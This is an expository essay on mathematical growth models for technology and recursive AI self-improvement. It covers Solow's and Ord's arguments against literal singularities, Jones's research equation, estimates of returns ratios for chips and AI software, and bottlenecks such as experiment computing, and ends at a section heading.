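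The economist Robert Solow raised the objection in *Perspectives on Growth Theory* (1994), writing that it is one thing for a quantity to pass every bound eventually and "quite another to say that it will exceed any stated bound before Christmas". He imagined an economy that invests a tenth of its output, where output is the stock of capital raised to the power 1.05. A 20 per cent rise in capital then raises output by slightly more than 21 per cent, a departure from proportionality that economists might never detect. Yet output becomes infinite in about 200 years.

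Solow warned against taking the 200 years literally. He was attacking models in which output is exactly proportional to capital, which gives exponential growth. Growth fades if output rises slightly less than proportionally and explodes if it rises slightly more, and he saw no reason to expect an economy to be exactly proportional.

Hakenes and Irmen (2005), in *On the Long-Run Evolution of Technological Knowledge*, turned the objection into a test for any equation for knowledge. Knowledge must not become infinite in finite time, and it must approach zero in the infinite past without ever reaching it.

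The power law dy/dt = k y^p passes the test only when p = 1. If p is above 1, y becomes infinite at a finite time in the future, and if p is below 1, y reaches zero at a finite time in the past. For example, if p is 1/2 and both k and the present level are 1, then y = (1 + t/2)^2, which was zero two units of time ago. If population also grows exponentially, p = 1 fails too, because some knowledge remains however far back one goes. An equation with p below 1 can then pass, but only from one exact starting level of knowledge.

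Almost every standard growth equation fails if it has to hold at all times, so that failure is a poor reason to reject only the ones with an infinity. Economists still use exponents below 1 because nobody expects the equation to describe the beginning of time. They could likewise use an exponent above 1 without believing what it predicts for the last moments before the infinity.

Sandberg quotes the two conditions and replies that he sees no reason to require a highly simplified model of a complex process to hold for an infinite time. Such a model may fit present and near-future growth well and then stop applying. He compares it to Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity, which both contain infinities that physicists take as signs of the theories' limits, not as reasons to drop them.

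One can judge Solow's example by how well it fits past growth. Its capital grows at 10 per cent a year at first, and at 20 per cent after 100 of the 200 years. Both rates are far higher than rich countries achieve, so one can reject these particular numbers without considering the infinity.

Several researchers fitted world population to a hyperbola, and in 1960 one team calculated that it would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. The fit looked good until about 1970, when population growth fell below the curve. According to Sandberg, the Russian physicist Sergey Kapitza later kept the underlying square law but allowed for the limited speed of human reproduction, which removed the infinity. The physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette have argued that an infinity, though never real, is a sign of an abrupt change to come. But population growth has slowed gradually, so an infinity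 may be a sign only that the equation will fail.

The three early modellers disagreed about what an infinity in the equations means. Solomonoff, like Sandberg, took it as a sign that the equations would stop being valid. Moravec weakened his assumptions to see when the infinity would disappear. Kurzweil reasoned more like the economists. In his correspondence with Moravec and Vinge, he thought infinite information so unlikely that he tentatively ruled out any growth faster than a double exponential.

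### The returns a singularity would need

In his 1998 essay *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson asked what the world economy would have to look like for growth to become extremely fast. He treated growth as a matter of supply and demand for investment. Savers supply capital if the return is high enough, and technology determines how many projects can pay that return.

The argument needs six quantities:

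- g is the growth rate of consumption per head, about 2 per cent a year when Hanson wrote.
- n is the growth rate of population, 1.4 per cent.
- d is the rate at which people discount the future, 3 per cent.
- M is the total return, to everybody, on the worst project that still gets money.
- i is the share of that return that the investor keeps. Hanson set it at 50 per cent, "somewhat arbitrarily".
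- s is the share of the world's capital that goes into making more capital.

People who expect to be richer next year need a larger reward for waiting, so the return they require rises with growth. With Hanson's standard assumption about attitudes to risk, this gives

i M = d + g.

Total growth has to come from the capital invested, so

g + n = s M.

The table solves these two equations for three growth rates. Its top row matches Hanson's estimates for 1995.

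| Growth in consumption per head | Return on the worst funded project (M) | Share of capital making more capital (s) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 10% | 34% |
| 10% a year | 26% | 44% |
| 100% a year | 206% | 49% |

Even the worst investment anyone makes has to become about twenty times as productive, though saving does not have to rise much. Hanson stressed the worst investment because investors race to start a promising project as soon as it offers an ordinary return, and this competition eliminates any return above that. A technology that makes only some projects far more productive may therefore do little for growth. It has to improve nearly every form of capital, and any input that lags becomes a bottleneck.

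Hanson listed two further conditions. Investment must on balance benefit people other than the investor, so i must be below 1. And s must be close to i, which he described as a careful balance. But his own equations produce this balance automatically when returns are very high, because savers who behave as he assumed will push s towards i without intending to.

This model also has an infinity. Combining the equations gives M = (d − n)/(i − s), which goes to infinity as s approaches 50 per cent. This is not a forecast, because the economy moves along the curve only as far as the available projects allow. That limit depends on technology, which the formula does not specify.

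Hanson estimated that s had risen from 13 per cent of i in 1750 to 68 per cent in 1995, and that the economy might reach the fast mode in about another 150 years. The 1750 figure is based on two countries, and he called its growth estimate very crude. He doubted that any single technology could bring the change sooner.

Hanson's conditions apply to consumption across the whole world economy. Solomonoff's research community spends $10 million a year, and it could grow a hundredfold without affecting the return on a new railway. The conditions are therefore a much stronger argument against computing quickly speeding up growth in the rest of the economy than against a runaway within computing.

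### Ceilings

The simplest way for growth to stop is for the quantity to run into a maximum. Sandberg gives the example of a universe with a finite number of useful facts, in which new ones become harder to find as fewer remain. Modellers usually represent this by multiplying the speed by 1 − y/K, where K is the ceiling. Exponential growth then becomes logistic growth, the familiar S-shaped curve. The square law becomes

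dy/dt = y^2 (1 − y/K).

If y starts at 1 and the ceiling is a million, the ceiling slows growth by 0.1 per cent when y is 1,000 and by 10 per cent when y is 100,000. Under the original square law, y becomes infinite at t = 1. With the ceiling, y has reached about 87,000 at that moment. If a unit of time is 2.9 years, as in Moravec's model with a two-year doubling time, y passes half a million 18 minutes later. The square law is therefore wrong about how growth ends, but it is a good guide to most of the growth and to when it happens.

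With a ceiling of 10, the same equation would be a bad guide, because the percentage growth rate would not even triple before it began to fall. So Sandberg's defence works only if the ceiling is far above the starting point, and the growth equations give no information about that.

Physics leaves a great deal of room for growth. Sandberg cites a limit of about 10^43 bits on the information that a one-kilogram system a metre across can hold. But growth may stop much lower. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord distinguishes the limits of intelligence itself from those of silicon chips, neural networks and the available training data. He adds that a particular starting system may get stuck before reaching any of them. Two explosions might therefore end at quite different levels. Ord notes that people discussing the subject sometimes assume the highest limit, and so imagine something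 close to omniscience.

### Benford's resistive term

In 1998, Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea of a singularity for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, and thirteen did. One of them, the physicist and science-fiction writer Gregory Benford, wrote that "every singularity can be made non-singular by a simple resistive term", and that such terms always exist. He meant that nothing works perfectly. Glitches and power failures happen, and people left behind might be hostile. His larger point was that a small group might advance out of sight while most of humanity took no part.

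As mathematics, the claim is true only if the resistance is strong enough. Suppose that a fixed fraction r of the quantity is lost in each unit of time:

dy/dt = y^2 − r y.

Starting from y = 1, y reaches infinity at t = 1 without resistance, at t = 1.39 if r is 0.5, and at t = 2.56 if r is 0.9. If r is 1, growth never starts, and if r is higher, y shrinks. This kind of resistance can prevent a runaway from starting, but it only delays one that has started, because y^2 soon becomes much larger than r y. A model of city growth that Sandberg describes behaves in the same way. Upkeep rises in proportion to a city's size, but if output rises more than proportionally and resources hold out, the city's size still reaches infinity.

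The resistance removes the infinity only if it grows about as fast as the feedback, as the ceiling term does near K. Benford gave no reason to expect glitches to grow that fast. In *Singularity*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (1998) made a similar complaint in less mathematical terms, asking why a superintelligence could not get around the resistance and why an interruption should be more than temporary.

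A single power failure that stops all work for a month only postpones the infinity by a month. But if something holds up the work for at least a week in every doubling, there can be at most about 52 doublings a year, and growth no longer becomes infinite in a finite time. Benford's glitches would also prevent the infinity if they came with every round of improvement and never became shorter than some minimum.

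### Rounds of improvement

Ord makes a general version of this point in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. In practice, improvement comes in rounds, whereas in a differential equation every gain speeds up the next one immediately. Somebody has to design, build and install a better chip before it can help with the next design. The length of a round, or generation time, could be decades for a successor to the lithography machines that print today's most advanced chips, months for a better training method, and seconds for a change to the software around a model.

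If improvement under the square law arrives once a year, each time adding y^2 to y, the yearly values starting from 1 are 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. The solution to the differential equation dy/dt = y^2, also starting from 1, becomes infinite after one year, when the yearly version has reached 2. The yearly version then grows roughly as a double exponential, but it is finite at every date. Larger gains would not change this, because there are only finitely many rounds before any date and each adds a finite amount.

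An infinity therefore needs infinitely many rounds in a finite time. Ord's theorem gives the exact requirement. Let T_n be the length of the nth round and y_n the capability at the end of it. Capability becomes infinite at a finite date if both of these conditions hold, and not otherwise:

- The sum T_1 + T_2 + T_3 + ... is finite. Ord names this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's puzzles about infinitely many steps.
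- As the rounds continue, y_n grows without bound. This is the boundlessness condition.

Suppose that both conditions hold, and let S be the total length of all the rounds. For any level of capability, some round takes capability above that level for good. That round ends before time S, because the rounds after it also take time. Capability therefore passes every level before time S.

If either condition fails, capability is finite at every date. If the lengths of the rounds add up to infinity, only finitely many rounds end before any given date, so capability is still finite then. If capability has an upper bound, it stays finite after any number of rounds.

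Meeting one condition by a wide margin does not make up for failing the other. Ord shows this with two cases. In the first, the nth round takes 1/n units of time and multiplies y by 2^y. The round lengths add up to infinity, so there is no singularity. In the second, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 units of time and adds only 1/n to y. The round lengths have a finite sum and y still grows without bound, so there is a singularity at about t = 100.6.

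If both processes start from 1, each takes slightly over two units of time to complete four rounds. By then, the process with a singularity ahead of it has reached 3.1, while the one without a singularity has reached a number with 620 digits.

The generation time differs from the doubling time. In the example with yearly rounds, each year contains more doublings than the last, so the doubling time shrinks towards zero, but the generation time stays at a year and there is no infinity. Ord therefore regards growth that is faster than exponential but never infinite as the normal case, although differential equations had made it seem like a curiosity. Hakenes and Irmen had already suggested in 2005 that economists might replace continuous time with discrete steps.

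Even if research does not come in neat rounds, with many projects overlapping and small improvements arriving all the time, capability stays finite as long as every improvement takes at least some minimum time to have an effect. If that minimum is three months, the speed of progress over the next three months depends only on capability levels already reached, which are finite. Capability is therefore finite at the end of those three months, and the same reasoning applies to the next three.

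The argument against a literal infinity is very strong, because it is hard to see how any real process could escape this limit. But it leaves open how short the rounds can become and how much growth happens before they stop getting shorter.

### Three months per doubling

Suppose each round doubles the speed of research, so that the next round takes half as long. As in the halving story, but with a slower start, the rounds take four years, two years, one year and so on, for a total of eight years. If every small gain took effect at once, the infinity would come after 4/ln 2, or about 5.8 years. Waiting for each round to finish delays the infinity by more than two years but doesn't prevent it, because each round still takes half as long as the one before.

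Now add a minimum length for a round.

| Year | No minimum | Minimum of three months | Minimum of one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 7.75 | 32 | 32 | 8 |
| 8 | Infinite | 64 | 16 |
| 9 | – | 1,024 | 32 |
| 10 | – | 16,384 | 64 |
| 13 | – | 67 million | 512 |

With a minimum doubling time of three months, speed has risen 32-fold by year 7.75 and rises 16-fold every year after that. Growth is then exponential again, with 16 times as many doublings per year as at the start. With a one-year minimum, speed at year 13 is over 100,000 times lower than with the three-month minimum. That difference between the two finite columns would matter far more to anyone living through the growth than the absence of an infinity in both.

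The same test applies to Solomonoff's forecast. For a budget of R = 0.1, his equations reach infinity after 11 years, and the research community reaches a hundred times its starting size after 10.9. If the price of computing can never halve in less than three months, the infinity disappears. This limit takes effect after 10.3 years, when the community is 16 times its starting size, and the community still reaches a hundred times its starting size after 11.2 years. With a minimum halving time of one year, it does so after 13.7 years. Limits of this kind delay the hundredfold gain by a fairly small amount, even though the gain comes just before the infinity in the original equations. A lower limit on the price itself would be a more serious threat to the forecast.

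Ord expects an intelligence explosion to go through similar phases. Progress begins at the exponential rate human researchers can sustain. The growth rate then rises as machines take over the work and shorten each round of improvement, until the rounds can get no shorter. Growth is then exponential again, at a higher rate, and levels off as capability nears its ceiling. This assumes each round improves capability by a constant factor. If each round added only a constant amount, growth in the fast phase would be linear.

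None of this makes the process safe. A competitor six months behind the leader is about 8 per cent slower when speed doubles every four years, but 75 per cent slower when it doubles every three months. Ord similarly warns of a widening gap and expects faster research to favour new capabilities over the safety work and public deliberation needed to deal with them.

AI progress can be dangerous even if its growth rate does not keep rising. In Ord's simplest example, AI speeds up its own development tenfold, a single time, and the curve of progress keeps its shape, so a decade of progress takes a year. Spending two months testing a new system would then mean giving up as much progress as spending twenty months would at the human pace.

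## How the economists' models differ

Solomonoff assumed that a researcher improves computing by the same percentage no matter how advanced computing already is. Moravec and Kurzweil argued over a similar assumption but had no measurement that could settle it. Later models treat the difficulty of research as an unknown number to be estimated from data. Most take the equation containing that number from growth economics.

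### Returns on thinking

Hanson built an early economist's model of thinking machines in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (1998), in which computers replace workers as the price of computing falls. According to Sandberg's summary, the economy then grows at least ten times as fast as now and doubles in months. One reason is that factories can build machines on demand, whereas people take years to grow up. But faster economic growth does not speed up technological progress in this model, so machines never accelerate research.

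In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) complained that such models ignore the core of Good's argument, in which machines smarter than people design machines smarter still. He thought the key quantity was the return on "cognitive reinvestment", the extra thinking ability a machine gains by using its thinking to improve itself.

He illustrated the idea with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron led on average to k new ones, so the reaction would grow if k was above 1 and die away if it was below. Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes. Growth was this slow only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came late, from the decay of fission products. If the immediate neutrons alone had given the same k, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. The return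 per round, k, is the same in both cases, but the time between generations is much shorter in the second.

Yudkowsky then described three views of AI. In the first, k is well below 1 and the result is an "intelligence fizzle". On this view, a machine that invests an amount of thinking w gets back only log w, because most problems need exponentially more computing for each further step. With w = 100 and natural logarithms, the first return is 4.605. Reinvesting it raises the return to 4.650, and the next attempt raises it to 4.651. In the second view, k is slightly above 1 and growth is steady and exponential, as in a world economy full of clever people who reinvest their discoveries. The third view, which Yudkowsky defended, puts k far above 1. He argued that human evolution had not needed exponentially more selection for each gain in ability, and that people had never been able to reinvest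 their discoveries in faster or larger brains.

He considered the problem closer to economics than to physics, because a rational investor looks for a way around an obstacle and buys improvements where they are cheapest, while a pile of uranium does nothing to counteract a control rod. He proposed that each side write down its curve of returns and state which historical observations would refute it.

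The philosopher Nick Bostrom offered a compact formula in his book *Superintelligence* (2014):

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort applied to improving the system, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to that effort. If the system itself supplies the effort, in proportion to its intelligence, then constant recalcitrance gives exponential growth. Growth is slower than exponential if recalcitrance rises as a power of intelligence, and intelligence reaches infinity in finite time if recalcitrance falls as a power of intelligence. The formula separates two questions that Good had treated as one, but it gives no way to measure recalcitrance.

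Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, trace the economics of the subject to *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017) by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, which derived conditions under which automation by AI would make economic growth accelerate or even explode. They also credit a 2023 model by Tom Davidson, which followed the computing power available for AI. They cite Good, Hanson and Yudkowsky, but not Solomonoff, Moravec or Kurzweil. Ord cites all three in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, and Sandberg had earlier presented them alongside the economists' growth models. In 1999, Hanson told Moravec's readers that they were reinventing fifty years of economics. Economists have since put the same feedback loop as Solomonoff's in their own models, apparently without knowing that he had described it.

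### Jones's equation

The economist Charles Jones published the equation behind most of the recent models in 1995:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1 − β).

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant for their productivity. The duplication parameter λ is 1 if doubling the number of researchers doubles progress, and lower if they partly repeat one another's work. The difficulty parameter β measures how fast percentage improvements get harder as technology advances.

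Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate of technology:

δ L^λ / A^β.

If the number of researchers stays constant and β is above zero, the growth rate of technology falls as A rises. The rate can stay steady only if L^λ rises as fast as A^β, which means technology grows at λ/β times the growth rate of the research workforce. In Jones's account, as Ord explains it, technology allowed the population to grow, and the growing population kept technology advancing.

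Now suppose that AI systems do the research. Let A measure the efficiency of their software, so that doubling A lets the same chips do twice as much research work. If C is the computing power assigned to research, the supply of labour is L = C A. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1 + λ − β).

With C constant, this is a power law with growth exponent 1 + λ − β, which exceeds 1 exactly when the returns ratio λ/β exceeds 1.

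Each time A doubles, the AI workforce also doubles, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. Further improvements also become harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. If λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, growth is about 15 per cent faster after each doubling, and A eventually becomes infinite. If β is 0.9 instead, growth is about 13 per cent slower after each doubling.

Ord uses r for the growth exponent, while several other papers use r for the returns ratio. Both quantities have a threshold at 1, but they are equal only at that threshold or when β is 1. For example, when λ = 1 and β = 0.5, the growth exponent is 1.5 and the returns ratio is 2.

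Solomonoff's research equation is Jones's with λ = 1 and β = 0, as is Moravec's for the case in which computers do all the research. Kurzweil's 2001 model with constant spending has λ = 1 and β = 1, which puts it exactly on the boundary. In Bostrom's terms, β = 1 means that recalcitrance is constant. With Solomonoff's β = 0, recalcitrance halves every time technology doubles, because the same research effort improves technology by a fixed percentage, which is a larger absolute gain when technology is more advanced.

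Ord points out that a model in which A is efficiency describes a growing supply of labour but not growing intelligence. He treats it as something like a lower bound, since AI researchers could also choose to make themselves smarter. Solomonoff's machines likewise stayed at the human level while their numbers grew. So the substitution L = C A did not fix the omission Yudkowsky had complained about.

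### Solomonoff's model with rising difficulty

In Jones's equation with AI labour, every AI researcher benefits at once from better software. In Solomonoff's model, the researchers are machines that somebody has to buy, and older machines never improve. This difference does not change the condition for an infinity, as the following derivation shows. The derivation does not come from a published source.

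Keep Solomonoff's buying equation, in which c is the size of the research community, x is computing power per dollar and R is the rate of spending:

dc/dt = R x.

Add duplication and rising difficulty to his research equation:

d ln x/dt = A c^λ x^(−β).

A is again Solomonoff's constant, not Jones's level of technology. The second equation is the same as dx/dt = A c^λ x^(1 − β). Dividing it by the first removes time:

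dx/dc = (A/R) c^λ x^(−β).

Multiply by x^β, so that each side contains one variable, and integrate from the starting point, where c and x are both 1:

(x^(1 + β) − 1)/(1 + β) = (A/R) (c^(1 + λ) − 1)/(1 + λ).

When the community is large, x is therefore proportional to c raised to the power (1 + λ)/(1 + β). Since dc/dt is R x, the community itself grows according to a power law with that exponent:

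p = (1 + λ)/(1 + β).

There are three outcomes:

- If λ exceeds β, p is above 1 and the community becomes infinite at a finite date.
- If they are equal, p is 1 and growth settles into an exponential.
- If λ is below β, the community grows like time raised to the power (1 + β)/(β − λ).

Solomonoff's values give p = 2, as before. Old machines slow the acceleration, but the threshold at which it begins is the same as in the economists' model because, during exponential growth, the stock of machines bought so far grows at the same rate as the computing power a dollar buys.

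The next table applies the result to Solomonoff's example of a budget that buys a tenth of a community in the first year (R = 0.1). λ stays at 1, and improvement gets harder.

| Difficulty (β) | Returns ratio (λ/β) | Years until the community grows 100-fold | Years until infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | 10.9 | 11.0 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 14.0 | 14.6 |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 29 | 71 |
| 1 | 1 | 36 | Never |
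| 1.25 | 0.8 | 46 | Never |
| 2 | 0.5 | 81 | Never |

Near the threshold, a small change in β greatly shifts the date at which the model reaches infinity, but has much less effect on the time needed for a hundredfold gain. Changing β from 0.8 to 1 removes the infinity and delays the hundredfold gain by about seven years. Whether the returns ratio is slightly above or below 1 therefore matters less for planning over the next few decades than the discussion around it suggests.

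### Estimates of the returns ratio

Economists' best evidence comes from computer chips. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that keeping up the two-year doubling of chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Density grew about 35 per cent a year, and research effort about 7 per cent. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a returns ratio of roughly 5. If λ is 1, β is 0.2, as in the second row of the table.

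Solomonoff was wrong to assume that hardware research does not get harder, but the past record suggests that it got harder slowly enough for his model still to reach infinity. However, the record gives only the ratio of λ to β, not their separate values. A λ of 0.5 with a β of 0.1 has the same ratio of 5, but it moves the infinity in his model from 14.6 years to about 23. The estimate also comes from decades of shrinking transistors and may not hold for whatever replaces them.

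There is less evidence for AI software. According to Cunningham and colleagues, *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) and *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) studied past software progress and found that software does not sustain acceleration by itself when the research workforce stays fixed. In Jones's notation, β is above zero. An explosion is still possible once AI systems do the research, because λ may be larger than β.

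Cunningham and colleagues estimate the returns ratio as Jones's equation suggests, by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by that of research effort. They define efficiency by how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given level of ability. They define research effort as an average of research staff and research computing, weighted by each input's share of spending. Both efficiency and effort appear to have roughly tripled each year, so their estimate is about 1, which is the threshold.

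Other figures in their review lead to very different answers. Estimates of the annual improvement in efficiency range from 1.5-fold to tenfold, depending on the size of the models and on whether the estimates cover only pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, or the whole process. Staff numbers at leading laboratories have grown two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year. The table shows what these figures imply for the returns ratio.

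| Annual gain in software efficiency | If research effort triples each year | If research effort doubles each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (pretraining, small models) | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 2.5-fold (pretraining, largest models) | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| 3-fold (pretraining) | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 3.5-fold (whole process) | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| 10-fold (whole process) | 2.1 | 3.3 |

The estimates range from a clear fizzle to a strong explosion. They also assume that software efficiency has been growing at a steady rate, and nobody outside the labs knows how the labs divide their research spending between people and computing. I think an estimate of about 1 leaves it largely unclear whether the ratio is above or below 1.

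Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* reaches a similar position by judgement. It gives about a 50 per cent chance that software improvements alone could keep progress accelerating, and about 65 per cent for improvements in chip technology. The higher figure for chips fits their better historical record.

### Bottlenecks

A returns ratio above 1 produces an explosion only if AI systems can replace every input to research that would otherwise run short. Moravec assumed they could when he added the contributions of people and computers.

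If AI takes over nine tenths of a project and does that part 10 times as fast as people did, the whole project goes 5.3 times as fast. If the AI is 100 times as fast, the project goes 9.2 times as fast. While people still do the other tenth, the project cannot go more than 10 times as fast, however fast the AI becomes. But if the human share falls to 1 per cent by the time the AI is 100 times as fast, the project goes about 50 times as fast. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, likewise find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if the automation of tasks advances quickly enough.

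Computing for experiments is harder to replace. Researchers have to train many trial models to find out which ideas work. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went on work other than the final training runs of its products. If more AI researchers share the same chips, many will be waiting for results.

Spending gives a rough idea of the effect. If a laboratory divides its budget efficiently, raising an input by 1 per cent raises research effort by 1 per cent multiplied by that input's share of the cost. Another estimate in the same review is that researchers' salaries make up around a third of the cost of training models. Doubling the number of researchers without adding computing would then raise research effort by only 26 per cent. This cuts the effective λ to a third of its value, so the returns ratio would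 have to exceed 3, instead of 1, for extra labour alone to make software progress accelerate. The true threshold may be lower, because better algorithms can also reduce the computing that experiments need.

This calculation assumes that labour can partly make up for missing computing. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well it can in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), but Cunningham and colleagues call the results inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories could test this by giving research teams random amounts of labour and computing, or more cheaply by asking managers how much they would gain from twice the researchers, twice the chips or both.

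Training computing might set a stricter limit. Most estimates of software progress assume that a model's ability depends on A × T, where A is software efficiency and T is the computing used to train it. In that case, better software can always make up for missing chips. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that many past improvements helped large models much more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme version with the formula

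ability = min(A, T) × T.

If T is fixed at 100, ability rises with A only up to 10,000, however good the software becomes. Under the usual formula, ability would already be 100,000 when A is 1,000. They add that the finding may arise because laboratories expected to have more chips every year, and so had little reason to look for algorithms that work well without additional chips.

Data could also be in short supply. In *Most Algorithmic Progress Is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge attributes most past gains to better training data. Some of these improvements, such as filtering internet text, can probably be made only once. But AI systems might be able to produce much more of other kinds of data, such as practice tasks for later models.

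### Several loops at once

Software is only one part of AI research. If AI systems also design better chips, progress in software and hardware speed each other up, and the two feedback loops together can cause an intelligence explosion even if neither would alone.

To see why, suppose that the supply of AI labour is the efficiency of the software times the power of the chips, and that AI labour improves both. During steady growth, software efficiency and chip power each grow at the growth rate of AI labour times their own returns ratio. Since AI labour is their product, its growth rate is the sum of theirs. Steady growth is therefore possible only if the two returns ratios add up to 1. Growth accelerates if they add up to more, as they would with ratios of 0.7 for software and 0.6 for chips.

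Davidson and colleagues work out the general condition for any number of linked research sectors. They also include an economic loop, in which higher output pays for further research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, they fully automate software research and 5 per cent of research in other sectors, and the model reaches a singularity within six years.

Their method represents the links as a table of numbers, or matrix. Each entry gives the percentage by which the growth of one quantity speeds up when another quantity rises by 1 per cent. Growth accelerates if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, a measure of how strongly the links amplify one another overall, is above 1. For the generalised Solomonoff system, the matrix is

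| Effect on | Of the community (c) | Of computing power per dollar (x) |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of the community, dc/dt | 0 | 1 |
| Growth of computing power, dx/dt | λ | 1 − β |

An eigenvalue μ of this matrix satisfies μ^2 = (1 − β)μ + λ. The dominant eigenvalue exceeds 1 exactly when λ exceeds β, which agrees with the result above, and is about 1.62 for Solomonoff's original values. A zero in the top left corner means that a larger community does not directly buy more machines.

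Economists had studied linked inputs of this kind well before 2026. Sandberg describes a growth model from the 1990s in which researchers use capital as well as labour. Knowledge grows in proportion to knowledge raised to the power θ times capital raised to the power β (a different β from Jones's). With a fixed population, knowledge can become infinite if θ + β is above 1, even when θ and β are each below 1.

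The economic loop also appears in Kurzweil's verbal law, where better technology attracts more money. To put that law into Solomonoff's system, let spending rise in proportion to x^η, so that η measures how strongly investors respond to better computing. The same derivation then gives an infinity when

λ(1 + η) > β.

With λ = 1 and β = 1.25, constant spending leads to a slowdown. If every 1 per cent improvement in computing per dollar raises spending by more than a quarter of 1 per cent, the model again reaches infinity in finite time. The owner of a profitable research community would very probably increase spending by at least that much, as long as they could raise the money.

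Forethought estimates about an 80 per cent chance that producing more chips would be enough on its own to keep progress accelerating, higher than its estimates for software or chip design. Machines can build more machines without having to keep finding new ideas. In their review of economic growth under advanced AI, Trammell and Korinek similarly conclude that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth across a wide range of models, while automating research would speed up the transformation but might not cause it alone. However, chip factories take years to build, so the chip-production loop is the slowest of the three to start.

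Software can change much faster, so many of these papers concentrate on it. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) model an explosion whose size depends on the initial speed-up from automation, the returns to further research and the distance to the physical limits of efficiency. They estimate a 60 per cent chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into one. The physical limits impose a ceiling on growth, which the equations of the 1980s and 1990s lacked.

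### How free the later models are

Jones's equation does not accommodate Moravec's logarithms or Kurzweil's chess argument, which supports Ord's claim that the early work allowed more freedom in the choice of functions. But the equation allows more freedom than Solomonoff's model, because he fixed λ at 1 and β at 0, while the economists let both vary.

The claim is also less true of the newest work. Cunningham and colleagues, whose paper appeared less than three weeks after Ord's, do not assume constant elasticities. They allow any function for the effect of technology and labour on progress, and ask how strongly progress responds at the present level. If AI ability enters research alongside the existing stock of algorithms, software accelerates when

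direct effect + (effect of ability on research × effect of software on ability) > 1.

All three effects are elasticities. In Jones's equation with AI labour, the direct effect is 1 − β and the product in brackets is λ, so the condition is again λ > β. In general, each elasticity can change as AI improves.

They also distinguish "self-sustaining acceleration", where growth speeds up without any increase in outside inputs, from an "intelligence explosion", which they define as infinite ability in finite time. Double exponential growth, which Ord says recent models miss, meets the first definition but not the second. In a short note for METR, two of the paper's writers explain that they avoid "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because some people use it for any feedback and others only for growth that is super-exponential or fully autonomous.

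Changing elasticities allow what Cunningham and colleagues call "growth spurts". Suppose training a model has two necessary steps, each of which uses half of the computing, and AI can speed up only the second. When the second step becomes ten times as efficient, training as a whole becomes about 1.8 times as efficient. A further 1 per cent improvement in that step then raises overall efficiency by only 0.09 per cent, compared with 0.5 per cent at the start. Progress can accelerate while the second step still uses a large share of the computing, but it then stalls, because overall efficiency can never more than double. A power law fitted to data from the spurt would predict that efficiency goes to infinity.

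The same paper separates the narrow ability to improve algorithms from the broad ability to do useful work elsewhere. Only the narrow ability has to feed back into research. AI systems could therefore get rapidly better at shortening training runs, where a program can check the result, while improving much more slowly at jobs without such a check. The early models could not represent this difference because each used a single measure of computing or knowledge for all abilities.

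This generality makes prediction harder. Anyone can calculate a date from Solomonoff's two constants and a budget. The test in Cunningham and colleagues shows only whether growth is speeding up now, and predicting anything further requires choosing functions again. The paper's economic version needs five more elasticities than the simpler model, and nobody has measured most of them well. Its equations also still assume that every improvement takes effect at once, so they leave out the generation time that made the difference between two minutes and a tenth of a second in Yudkowsky's reactor.

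## The models against the record

A long enough record can rule out some growth curves, even though whether a growth equation ends in an infinity depends on levels nobody has reached. The table compares a pure exponential with two of Moravec's curves from 2003, which have growth exponents of 1.01 and 1.05 and become infinite at t = 100 and t = 20, respectively.

| Time (t) | Exponential | Exponent 1.01 (n = 100) | Exponent 1.05 (n = 20) |
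|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.39 | 7.54 | 8.23 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 37,600 | 1,050,000 |

If computing speed doubles every two years, t = 2 corresponds to about six years of data and t = 10 to about 29. The third curve is only 11 per cent above the exponential after six years, but it is 48 times as high after 29 years, which is half the time it takes to become infinite.

In practice the curves are harder to tell apart, because nobody knows the growth rate in advance and everyone chooses the exponential that fits best. An exponential drawn through both ends of the n = 20 curve over the first six years stays within 3 per cent of it. Over 29 years the gap reaches a factor of three, which good data would reveal. Moravec and Kurzweil agreed that the history available to them could not show which kind of curve was right.

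### Six records of computing

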